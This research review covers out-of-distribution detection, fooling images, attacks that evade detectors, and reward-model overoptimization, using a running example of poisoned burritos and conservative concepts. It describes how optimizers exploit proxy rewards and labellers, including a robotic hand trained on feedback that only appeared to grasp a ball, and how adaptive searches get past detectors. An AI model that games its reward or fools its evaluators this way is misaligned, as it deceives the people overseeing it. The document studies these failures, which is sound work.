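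Extra directions make unfamiliar inputs much harder to detect. Suppose a network has 1,000 independent features, and an unfamiliar input differs from the familiar ones in only one of them, by 5 standard deviations. The squared distance of a familiar input from the mean averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. The unusual feature adds about 24, which is only about half a standard deviation and too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. If the detector used only 32 features, including the unusual one, the average would be 32 and the standard deviation 8, so the same 24 would be three standard deviations and easy to detect.

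However, the designer has to know which features to keep. Using the 32 directions that best revealed ImageNet-OOD images made the detector worse at recognising textures and wildlife photographs. The spread of the familiar data does not reliably show which features to keep. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured spread with an equal spread in every direction, the fit to the familiar features got worse but detection of ImageNet-OOD images steadily improved.

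A poisoned burrito could go undetected because the network's features don't respond to the toxin. Even if they do respond, that response may be one signal among a thousand, and trainers can pick it out only if they know which poison to expect.

Logit methods also fail in other ways. Some familiar images are ambiguous, such as an ImageNet photograph that shows objects from several classes. Detectors could hardly distinguish these from ImageNet-OOD images, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Conversely, a small network trained to separate cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks nearly as confidently as it did real trucks. Across the 14 networks and three unfamiliar sets, the maximum softmax probability missed 66.5% of unfamiliar images on average.

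They found a similar pattern with a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On sentence pairs based on image captions, which were absent from its training data, the logit methods missed at least 95%. A detector that flagged 5% of inputs at random would do about as well. But these pairs have the same three possible answers as the training data, so the model may handle them correctly. As Li and colleagues say, designers have to decide whether a system should cope with changed conditions or flag them.

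### Ensembles, scale and known outliers

Li and colleagues then examined common proposals for improving detection. Combining features with logits helped on some datasets but not others. Another proposal is to train an *ensemble* of networks and treat their disagreement as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues object that disagreement reflects uncertainty about the network's parameters, which shrinks with more familiar data even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They trained a linear layer on fixed features to separate aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and tracked which parameter values remained plausible. With more data, detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network.

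This result is most convincing for a linear layer, because enough data can determine all its parameters. Large networks can agree on every familiar input and still disagree on unfamiliar ones, so ensembles of them may still be of some use for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Larger networks trained on more varied data helped more, because they learn features that distinguish more things. Across 54 networks, those that classified ImageNet images more accurately generally also detected unfamiliar ones better. But progress on ImageNet-OOD was slow. Even for DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect, and the best real detector did worse. Some of the gains also came from networks that were no longer unfamiliar with the ImageNet-OOD images, because their earlier training included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which those images come.

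Outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes on CIFAR-10 but not of handwritten digits. It also reduced the network's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes under changed conditions, because training it to be uncertain about many inputs made it generalize less. Adding an explicit "other" class was no more reliable. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", classified bottles and cans as "other" but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like the familiar classes.

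*Decodable but Not Detectable*, the 2026 paper that found the contaminated benchmark, supports this diagnosis. On a different set of tests, it found a similar gap between an oracle and a detector without labels.

Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input is out-of-distribution. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on the kind of density ratio that Le Lan and Dinh recommended, so designers again need some idea of what the unfamiliar inputs are like.

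### When detection is possible in principle

Theorists have studied how well a learner can classify a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs after seeing only familiar ones. If the two distributions overlap, some mistakes are unavoidable, because the same input can come from either. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves several impossibility theorems of this kind and gives conditions under which learning is possible.

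Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that ruling out overlap isn't enough, disproving a 2022 conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The familiar examples always leave gaps, and unfamiliar inputs might lie in any of them. No learner can succeed for every pair of distributions, even with no limit on how many examples it can use before it stops.

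Stronger assumptions make learning possible. In the table, a "fixed number" means the designer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough for any distribution that satisfies the assumptions.

| Assumption | Can a learner succeed? |
|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar regions don't overlap | No |
| A known minimum distance separates them | Yes, and with a fixed number if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
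| No overlap, and the density of one side changes only gradually | Yes, and with a fixed number under the same condition |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the familiar distribution has a density | Yes, but not with a fixed number |

The main successful method closely resembles the closure from learning theory. It accepts an input only if the input would be familiar under every pair of distributions that satisfies the assumptions and fits the examples. Like the closure, it never accepts an unfamiliar input as long as the assumptions hold.

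If designers know that unfamiliar inputs are always more than a distance τ from familiar ones, the method accepts everything within τ of an example and rejects everything else. This is the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and a threshold of τ, with distances measured between the inputs themselves.

The guarantee may require an enormous number of examples. Dividing the range of each feature into ten intervals gives 100 cells for two features and 10^100 for 100 features. If familiar inputs are spread through all the cells and τ is about the width of a cell, the learner needs examples in a large share of those cells.

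Assuming a gap is also hard to justify for burritos. Molecule by molecule, a good burrito is much closer to the same burrito with a trace of botulinum toxin than to another good burrito. A useful gap exists only if the designers measure distance by the properties that make a burrito safe. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work on benchmarks because the data there have convenient properties, such as a clear separation between familiar and unfamiliar classes.

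### Using a detector to guard a goal

A good benchmark score lets designers estimate how often a detector will miss unfamiliar inputs, provided those inputs resemble the ones in the test. If a kitchen camera sometimes sees pizzas and the test set contains similar pictures, the measured miss rate is a reasonable guide. Tests that vary conditions such as lighting also give some evidence about whether the detector will still accept a good burrito when those conditions change.

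The score provides much less evidence about poisoned burritos, because a poisoned burrito still belongs to the class "burrito". A network can classify it confidently and correctly without the detector flagging it. Even a perfect OOD detector wouldn't provide the boundary of a conservative concept. A burrito from a new shop comes from a different distribution than the examples, but it may still be good. The concept should exclude instances that the examples don't show to be good, and novelty is only a rough guide to which instances those are.

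Finally, miss rates are measured on inputs chosen without regard to the detector, but an optimizer can keep trying different inputs until one is accepted. At the 45% miss rate in the example above, a system that tries five unrelated kinds of unfamiliar object has about a 95% chance of getting at least one accepted.

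## Checking the network's confidence on unnatural inputs

A system that searches for something its classifier will accept can try inputs unlike anything in a test set, including ones that aren't photographs or don't show anything that exists. The classifier may be more confident about these inputs than about real objects.

Suppose a network learns to separate burritos from hot dogs by their width, with a score gap of 2 × (width in cm − 6) in favour of "burrito". An ordinary burrito 8 cm wide has a gap of 4, which the softmax turns into 98.2% confidence. A burrito a metre wide has a gap of 188, which gives a confidence indistinguishable from 100%. Training doesn't correct this because no training example is close to that wide. The classifier's confidence grows with the input's distance from the dividing line, however far the input is from any training example.

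### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for *fooling images*, which people can't recognise but a network classifies with high confidence. Their program kept the highest-scoring image so far for each class. It repeatedly made a randomly altered copy of one of these images, and the copy replaced the current image for any class in which it scored higher. One version started from random noise and altered the pixels directly. Another evolved small networks that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns.

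Both versions fooled a network trained to read handwritten digits. Within 200 generations, its median confidence reached 99.99% on images that looked nothing like digits. AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, was harder to fool. Across its 1,000 classes, its median confidence was 88% for the patterns but only 22% for the noise, though confidence in the noise exceeded 99% for 45 classes. The researchers also tried *gradient ascent*, which repeatedly adjusts every pixel to raise a class's score. This produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence.

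Many of the patterns contained a feature of the class they were assigned to. The "baseball" image had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" image had a grid of buttons. Some patterns repeated a feature many times, and deleting the extra copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Evidently, an image can get a high "baseball" score if it has the features that distinguish baseballs from the other 999 classes, even if it doesn't show a baseball.

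*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated these tests on two newer networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and added a simpler method. The method starts with a black image, sets one randomly chosen colour value to a random level, and keeps the change only if the confidence in the target class rises. The table shows the median confidence across the 1,000 classes when each method had 50,000 tries per class.

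| Method | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns | 99% | 82% | 92% |
| Evolved noise | 99.9% | 80% | 99.5% |
| A few pixels on black | 97% | 98% | 99.6% |

The noise had done badly on AlexNet in 2014 largely because the search made only about 8,000 tries per class. The new method changed less than 4% of the pixels, so the networks were almost certain about nearly blank images. The method worked less well for some classes on ResNet-50, where the mean confidence was only 80%. The networks date from 2015 and 2020, so neither is current, but Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, found a related failure: classifiers still correctly label photographs altered beyond human recognition.

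Training on fooling images as an extra class gave mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues retrained the digit network 15 times, adding new fooling images each time, and evolution still found images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, one round of retraining reduced the median confidence for evolved patterns from 88% to 12%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 *recognisable* pictures made by the same pattern-drawing method into the "fooling" class. It had learned what such patterns look like. Similarly, a burrito classifier trained to reject botulinum might learn to exclude only botulinum.

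Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network, which is a weaker defence. This reduced the median for evolved noise on ResNet-50 from 80% to 3%, but had no such effect on the other two networks. With 150,000 tries per class, their own method still reached more than 97% on all three.

### Why confidence grows with distance

Many image networks are built from *ReLUs*, units that output max(0, t) for an input t. A network of ReLUs and linear layers divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region, the class scores are linear, f(x) = Vx + a, where V and a are fixed for that region. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this to prove that confidence approaches 100% along almost any ray from the origin:

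1. Multiply an input x by a growing number α. Each region is convex, so once the ray leaves a region it can't come back. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually stays in one of them.
2. In that region, the gap between the fastest-growing class k and any other class j is α(v_k − v_j)·x + (a_k − a_j), where v_k and v_j are the rows of V for the two classes. The gap grows without limit.
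3. The softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so the confidence in class k tends to 1.

If there are two classes and the gap between their scores grows by 0.1 per unit of the input's distance from zero, the gap reaches 10 at a distance of 100. The network's confidence is then 1/(1 + e^−10), or 99.995%. If all the scores are divided by 10, as in a common method for correcting overconfidence, the network still reaches this confidence, but at a distance of 1,000.

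The theorem requires that no two classes have identical rows of V in any region, which Hein and colleagues expect of any normally trained network. The exceptional rays are those on which two classes tie for the fastest growth. The proof covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, and the usual kinds of pooling. It doesn't cover ViT-B/16, because transformer attention isn't piecewise linear, so the theorem can't explain why that network was so easy to fool.

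It also assumes that inputs can grow without limit, whereas pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore took random noise images and multiplied them until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. For CIFAR-10, the median multiplier was 8.1. They then made the images valid again by reducing every value above the maximum to the maximum, which at a multiplier of 8 affects about seven in eight values. The network still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of these images. Across the four datasets they tried, the lowest share was 98.7%.

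### What the repairs guarantee

Hein and colleagues first trained the network to spread its confidence evenly over the classes on noise images. This worked on similar noise, but searches near noise images still found inputs on which a CIFAR-10 network averaged 98.5% confidence. They then trained on the worst input that a search could find near each noise image, which they called ACET. Average confidence after the search fell to 11%, close to the 10% that an even spread over ten classes would give, and test error didn't rise. But average confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which belong to other classes, stayed at 76%. The theorem also still applies to networks trained with ACET, and a multiplier of about 45 instead of 8 was enough to produce 99.9% confidence again.

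**Density estimates.** A guarantee far from the data requires a different kind of model. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, added two density estimates to the classifier, p(x|in) for familiar inputs and p(x|out) for a broad collection of other images. With M classes and equal weight on the two kinds of input, the probability of class y becomes

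[p(y|x, in) × p(x|in) + (1/M) × p(x|out)] / [p(x|in) + p(x|out)].

Suppose there are ten classes, the original network assigns 100% confidence to one of them, and the density for other images is 1,000 times the density for familiar ones. The corrected confidence is (0.001 + 0.1)/1.001, or about 10.1%. Both densities are sums of bell curves, and the curves for other images are wider. As an input moves far from the data in any direction, the density for familiar images therefore shrinks faster, and the confidence approaches 1/M.

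The same formula gives an upper limit on confidence throughout a ball around a chosen point. Meinke and Hein took 200 noise images, found balls around them in which their CIFAR-10 model's confidence could not exceed 11%, and searched those balls for inputs that would fool other methods. A search succeeded if it found an input on which the other method's confidence was higher than the median for familiar images.

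| CIFAR-10 network | Test error | Searches that succeeded | AUROC on CIFAR-100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.6% | 100% | 0.873 |
| Outlier exposure | 4.7% | 100% | 0.953 |
| ACET | 6.1% | 0% | 0.869 |
| Density estimates | 5.8% | 0% | 0.942 |

The balls were chosen to suit the model with density estimates, so it was bound to do best in them. Outlier exposure failed there despite doing best on real photographs of new classes, so resisting strange noise and recognizing nearby classes are evidently separate abilities. The new model's good result on CIFAR-100 probably comes from training on other images, which outlier exposure also does. Accuracy fell only slightly on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the test error rose from 23.3% to 25.9%.

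**Certified bounds near outliers.** *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) points out that bell curves are too crude to give any guarantee close to complex images. One can instead calculate an upper bound on the confidence when every pixel of an outlier may change by up to a fixed amount. *Interval bound propagation* does this one layer at a time. For example, if a unit computes 2a − 3b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its value lies between −0.1 and 0.9. After a ReLU, the range is 0 to 0.9, which the next layer takes as its input range.

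*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) describes whole classifiers trained to keep this upper limit low around outliers. A digit classifier trained this way separated digits from letters very well, although its training data contained no letters. But the ranges widen at each layer, so the method needs shallow networks. The paper reports almost no loss of accuracy, but Meinke and colleagues consider its 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 far below what good networks achieve.

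They avoided most of this drawback by certifying only a small separate network, which estimates the probability q that an input is familiar. An ordinary classifier of any depth distinguishes between the classes. With K classes, the final confidence can't exceed 1/K + q(K − 1)/K. For ten classes, if q stays below 0.2 throughout a ball of inputs, the confidence there stays below 28%. Requiring the small network's last layer to have only negative weights also prevents q from approaching 1 far from the data.

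The certificate covers only small changes to a particular input, and it is useful only if q is already low for that input. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), a survey, notes that methods in this family depend heavily on the quality of the outliers used in training.

**Distance-based outputs.** Hein and colleagues also proved that the confidence of a *radial basis function* network approaches 1/K far from the training examples, where K is the number of classes. Each class score is a weighted sum of exp(−γ × squared distance) over the training examples, so all the scores approach zero as the distances grow. If γ is 1, there are ten classes, and the weights for any two classes differ by at most 100 when summed over the examples, then the confidence in each class is between 9% and 11% for any input more than about 2.6 units from every example.

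They didn't measure such a network's accuracy, and they called a similar result for a class of neural networks an important open problem. If designers put a distance-based layer on top of a neural network, the guarantee applies to distances between features. A network like the one Li and colleagues trained, in which dogs and cats had almost the same features, would still classify dogs as cats.

**Bayesian last layers.** Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, kept the trained network but replaced the fixed weights of its last layer with a bell curve of plausible weights. For two classes, if the score gap has mean m and standard deviation s under this distribution, the confidence is approximately that of a gap of

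m / √(1 + πs²/8).

Far from the data, m and s both grow in proportion to distance, so their ratio levels off. In the earlier example, m grows by 0.1 per unit of distance. If s grows at the same rate, the corrected gap never exceeds 1.6 and the confidence levels off at about 83% instead of approaching 100%. If s grows half as fast, the confidence levels off at 96%. The theorem guarantees a limit below 100%, but that limit can still be high.

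The correction doesn't move the dividing line between two classes, so accuracy stays the same. But it reduces confidence on familiar images, from 96% to 76% on average in a test with two CIFAR-10 classes. Fitting the last layer for the full CIFAR-10 network took 23 seconds, and classifying the test set took 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2.

The theorem doesn't cover more than two classes, and the experiments with more classes were less consistent than Kristiadi and colleagues' summary suggests. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method lowered average confidence from 99% to 17% for CIFAR-10 but left it at 99.9% for handwritten digits. Applying the method to all the layers, which needs more computation, reduced the figure for digits to 56%. The last-layer method made little difference on inputs closer to the data. For example, the AUROC for a CIFAR-10 network shown house numbers rose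 from 0.958 to 0.964.

### The highest-scoring input

For an ordinary network, gradient ascent usually ends in an image that people can't recognise. Nguyen and colleagues could make the images more recognisable by adding a penalty on extreme pixel values, but the network was slightly less confident in these images than in the less recognisable ones. The improvement therefore came from the researchers' penalty, not from the network's confidence score.

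*Adversarial training* changes this by training a network on images that a search has altered, within a small limit, to maximize the network's error. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019) took one such classifier and changed images to maximize its class scores. This was enough to generate recognizable images, fill in missing parts of images and turn one kind of object into another.

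The gradients may be one reason. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that the gradients of an ordinary classifier can change arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy. Ordinary training therefore need not make the direction of steepest increase point toward a more typical member of the class. Adversarial training constrains the gradients because it uses them to find its altered images.

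*MAGIC* (2022) describes two competing explanations. Adversarial training may teach the network higher-level features, or it may just keep the gradients close to the directions in which real images vary. The difference matters for a goal concept because, if only the gradients have improved, a search that ignores them, such as the random pixel changes in *SPOOF*, might still find nonsense with a high score. Gupta and colleagues tested only ordinary networks, so their results don't settle this. Adversarial training also tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images, and *MAGIC* uses a milder form to limit the reduction.

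Later work often combines a classifier with a generator. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses a classifier to steer a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise. The pictures are better when the classifier is adversarially trained than when it is trained ordinarily. But much of their naturalness comes from the generator, so their quality is weak evidence about which images the classifier would accept in an unrestricted search.

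*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) generates images in many styles using models trained only to discriminate, and argues that careful optimization can sometimes replace a trained generator. So a model that accepts nonsense may also contain enough information to produce a natural picture, and the result depends on the search. A designer making pictures can choose a careful search, but an optimizer rewarded only for the score is not steered toward natural pictures.

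## Testing the boundary against an optimizer

An optimizer that tries enough candidates will find some strange ones that a detector accepts, but it keeps only the accepted candidate that scores highest on its objective. Whether that candidate is strange depends on how many strange candidates the search covers and how well they score.

### How selection acts on a detector's mistakes

Suppose a detector wrongly accepts 1 strange burrito design in 10,000. If an optimizer searches a million strange designs, about 100 will pass. Suppose a million ordinary designs also pass, and the optimizer picks the cheapest accepted design. If the savings in each group follow a bell curve, the chance that it picks a strange design depends on the means and spreads of the two curves.

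| Savings from the strange designs, compared with the ordinary ones | Chance that a strange design wins |
|---|---|
| Same average and same spread | 0.01% |
| Average higher by 2 standard deviations, same spread | 22% |
| Average higher by 3 standard deviations, same spread | 92% |
| Same average, twice the spread | 53% |
| Same average, three times the spread | 99% |

In the first row, the 100 strange designs win only in proportion to their share of all designs. The best of a million ordinary designs is typically about 4.9 standard deviations above average, while the best of 100 is about 2.5 above. Doubling the spread of the strange designs raises their best to about 5, which is enough to win half the time. A wide spread is plausible because an ordinary burrito needs real beans and a real tortilla, whereas a strange one might contain no food.

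Strange designs also cause little trouble if many ordinary designs reach the maximum possible score and the system breaks ties at random. A better detector helps too, but a larger search can cancel the improvement. If the detector were 100 times better, only one strange design would pass, and with three times the spread, the system would still choose it about 5% of the time. Searching over 100 times as many strange designs would then bring the number that pass back to 100.

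These figures assume that the search samples designs without using the detector's score. A search that uses the score can make a series of small changes that each raise it, and may find a mistake long before it has tried 10,000 designs.

### Attacks on image detectors

Researchers have studied guided searches of this kind mainly with adversarial examples, such as the altered photo of a panda that a classifier labelled a gibbon. Many researchers hoped that detecting such images would be easier than labelling them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six did much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attack that wasn't designed to evade them. Attacks that were designed to evade the detectors got past all ten. Five detectors provided no extra protection, three provided a little, and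 two helped only on simple datasets.

One of the ten added an "adversarial" class to a network that reads handwritten digits. The new network caught 98.5% of adversarial examples made for the original. But an attack on the new network succeeded every time, with changes to the image only about 10% larger on average. The network had learned to recognise the examples produced by one search, so a different search could find examples it missed.

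Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely related. Suppose a detector labels an original image correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every version within a distance ε of it. One can then build a classifier that labels every version within ε/2 correctly:

1. Given an altered image, run the detector. If it accepts the image, use its label.
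2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of the altered image for something it accepts, and use that label.

The search always succeeds, because the original image is within ε/2 of the altered one. Every image in the search area is also within ε of the original, so any that the detector accepts has the right label. The argument resembles the result that an error-correcting code can correct half as many errors as it can detect.

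The classifier is impractical because the second step may take an enormous amount of computation. But it needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that data appears to limit robust classifiers more than computation does. He therefore used the theorem to check published claims. One detector had a claimed accuracy of 75% against changes of up to 2.9 units, which implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45 units. The best known classifier had 30% accuracy. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far better than any that existed, mostly because the designers hadn't tested their detectors against attacks that adapted to them. Another detector was claimed to resist changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit.

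The argument also applies to a conservative concept that accepts good burritos and rejects every bad one, even after alterations of up to ε. To classify a burrito altered by up to ε/2, one can search for an accepted burrito within ε/2 of it. The search will find the original if it was good, and will find nothing if the original was bad. So allowing a concept to reject doubtful cases can double the size of the alterations it withstands, but doesn't avoid the difficulty of telling good from bad under attack.

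### Recent robust detectors

Detectors of unfamiliar images have the same weakness. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) altered unfamiliar images to make them look familiar to a CIFAR-10 network. They changed each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its full range. With the maximum softmax probability as the detector, the AUROC fell to 0.04, meaning that the detector almost always rated the altered images as more familiar than real CIFAR-10 images.

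Their method makes 25 copies of an image, adds random noise to each and takes the median of the detector's scores. If the median is high enough, the method adds a bonus that is larger when the 25 scores agree closely, because scores for unfamiliar images tend to vary more. The table shows the AUROC for one version at different noise levels.

| Noise level | No attack | Changes up to 2/255 | Up to 4/255 | Up to 8/255 |
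|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

More noise protects against stronger attacks but makes the detector worse on unaltered images. Against attacks of size 8/255, every setting performs close to guessing or worse. These attacks targeted only the underlying score and ignored the noise and the bonus. In a small test by Stoica and colleagues, attacks designed to target the complete method did slightly less damage than the standard ones.

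Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, report much better results from training the network on altered images. On CIFAR-10, their AUROC was 0.96 without an attack and 0.93 under the worst of five attacks, again with changes of up to 8/255. These figures aren't comparable with those from the 2026 tests, which ran for 40 steps and aimed directly at a familiarity score. Li, Chang and Chen used general-purpose attacks from a standard toolbox, each running for ten steps. Such attacks are usually designed to change a network's label, which doesn't necessarily make an unfamiliar image look familiar. Li, Chang and Chen also warn that training on one kind of attack may not protect against others.

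All these tests limit how far an image may change. The limit makes sense for an attacker who wants the change to go unnoticed, and it lets researchers assume that the correct label stays the same. But an optimizer designing a burrito has no original to stay close to and can choose every ingredient. A detector that fails within a limit of 8/255 has holes in its boundary even close to real images, while passing is little evidence about designs further away.

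### Overoptimizing a reward model

A *reward model* is a network trained on human judgements to score a system's outputs. Developers use reward models to train language models, so researchers can study how a learned goal performs against an optimizer that isn't limited to small changes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimization pressure increases. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller proxy models on most of these labels, then optimized answers against a proxy while tracking the gold score. One method, *best-of-n*, generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The other, reinforcement learning, trains the language model to produce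 answers that the proxy scores higher.

Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. The gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. In both cases the gold score rises and then falls. For best-of-n, it peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data delayed or reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

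They also explain why an imperfect proxy need not cause a decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true score X plus independent noise Z, both following bell curves with an average of zero. Among answers with a proxy score of s, the true score averages

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy score is real and the other half is noise. The true score never falls on average in that case, so the observed declines must have another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute them mostly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. This resembles the case where the strange burritos have a wider spread of savings, since the errors are largest on unusual candidates and the optimizer selects high scores wherever they occur.

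*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in *direct alignment algorithms*, which train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fit their results well, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the true score.

The curve can also take other shapes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that select among finished answers. Depending on the conditions, the true score could rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then rise. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that optimization selects. For example, a proxy that adds 10 points to every true score is wrong about every answer, but it does no harm because it still ranks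 them correctly.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In their model, each possible answer has an independent true quality drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the training data contain M comparisons, a share p of all answers is relevant to a given question, and the KL divergence is at most K, then the expected gain from optimization is at most

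σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the logarithm is about 8.7, so the gain can't exceed 4.2σ. Best-of-n reaches a divergence of 8.7 with about 16,000 answers. Optimizing harder doesn't raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Ten times as much data would raise the limit only to 4.7σ.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The square root of the logarithm of M fitted the gains well, with R² between 97% and 99%. However, their theoretical model understates the danger of choosing an untested option. In the model, an answer that appears in no comparison has average quality in expectation, so choosing one by mistake only loses the gain, whereas an untested burrito could be much worse than average. They mention a related 2026 model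 by Marklund and colleagues, in which an agent that optimizes over a large set of outcomes causes a catastrophe with high probability.

Developers can collect new judgements on the optimized answers, retrain the reward model and continue optimizing. Gao and colleagues calculate that this adds βd log k to the final gold score if α and β stay the same and each of k rounds covers an equal share of the distance d. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work by Wolf and colleagues that also found diminishing gains from repeated retraining. Ensembles of reward models can also reduce overoptimization.

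### Correct labels for strange cases

Retraining on what a search finds is a form of adversarial training. A reader of Yudkowsky's Arbital page suggested that classifiers trained on adversarial examples might already be learning more conservative boundaries. This is plausible for small changes to a photograph, because the altered image keeps the original's label and nobody has to judge it.

When an optimizer designs the whole object, somebody has to judge it. Gao and colleagues mention that labellers can choose options that only appear to match what they want. In one example, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. Their own experiments leave this problem out, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. With human labels, the proxy score and even the labellers' approval could keep rising while the outcome got worse.

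Repeated rounds of training can concentrate labelling mistakes. Suppose a search finds 1,000 bad burritos that the current concept accepts, and labellers recognise 990 of them as bad. Retraining may exclude those 990, but the other ten are now positive examples, which can lead the new concept to accept more like them. The next search will tend to find the kinds of burrito that fooled the labellers, since the classifier has learned to reject the kinds they recognised. More rounds don't fix this unless the labellers get better tests for bad burritos.

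Trainers could give a negative label to every case they can't judge. This fits the purpose of a conservative concept, but it doesn't help with a poisoned burrito that everyone confidently calls good. The learner may also generalize from the uncertain cases to anything similar, and so reject some good burritos.

### Loopholes in the definition of conservative

A system that stays near the middle of its positive examples may avoid some of these problems, because it doesn't search for extremes. But Yudkowsky's worry about loopholes in the definition of "conservative" still applies, though he thought the central idea might be simple enough to have none.

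On his Arbital page, he suggested a second check for instances that pass the first. The system would treat an instance as "exceptional", and so not conservative, if it were the only otherwise acceptable instance with a property the system was optimizing for. Suppose every acceptable burrito costs at least two dollars except for one that costs a cent. If the system is optimizing for low price, the second check would reject the one-cent burrito even if nobody could say what was wrong with it.

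This targets the selection effect directly. When a search picks the best of a million ordinary designs, the second best usually scores almost as well, on average about 0.2 standard deviations lower if scores follow a bell curve. A strange design may score far above everything else. But the test fails if the search finds two one-cent burritos with the same defect, because neither is unique. The definition would have to group similar instances and specify how large a gap counts.

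Yudkowsky also saw a reflective difficulty, one that arises when the system reasons about itself. Any event the system plans is special because the system planned it. Only one burrito is ever "the burrito I have chosen to make", so if that counts as a special property, the check rejects every plan. The designers would have to exclude such properties without also excluding the ones that reveal a loophole. The system could instead flag exceptional cases for people to check, but those are the hardest cases to judge.

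### Turner's objection

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner objects to the design itself. He argues that people should not build agents that search for inputs their evaluator overrates. If a planner aims for a high rating from an evaluator, it can exploit any error the evaluator makes. The evaluator then has to stay accurate against a search that may be more capable than it is, and improving the planner makes this harder.

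The alternative is an agent that values the outcome itself. For example, one cook might want guests to eat well, while another wants a high score from a food inspector. Both can be wrong about what makes a good burrito, but only the second has a reason to look for a burrito that fools the inspector. The first would regard such a burrito as a failure. On this view, the first cook doesn't need to judge every conceivable burrito correctly, because they aren't looking for the ones they would misjudge.

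One reply is that selection can favour answers the reward model overrates even when nothing is trying to fool it. Best-of-n simply keeps the answer with the highest score, and the true score still falls if n is large enough. A cook who sincerely compared a billion recipes might also choose one whose merits the cook had overestimated. Turner's alternative is therefore safer only if the agent also avoids very wide searches, for instance by considering a few familiar recipes, or if it recognises that a recipe that looks far too good is probably a mistake.

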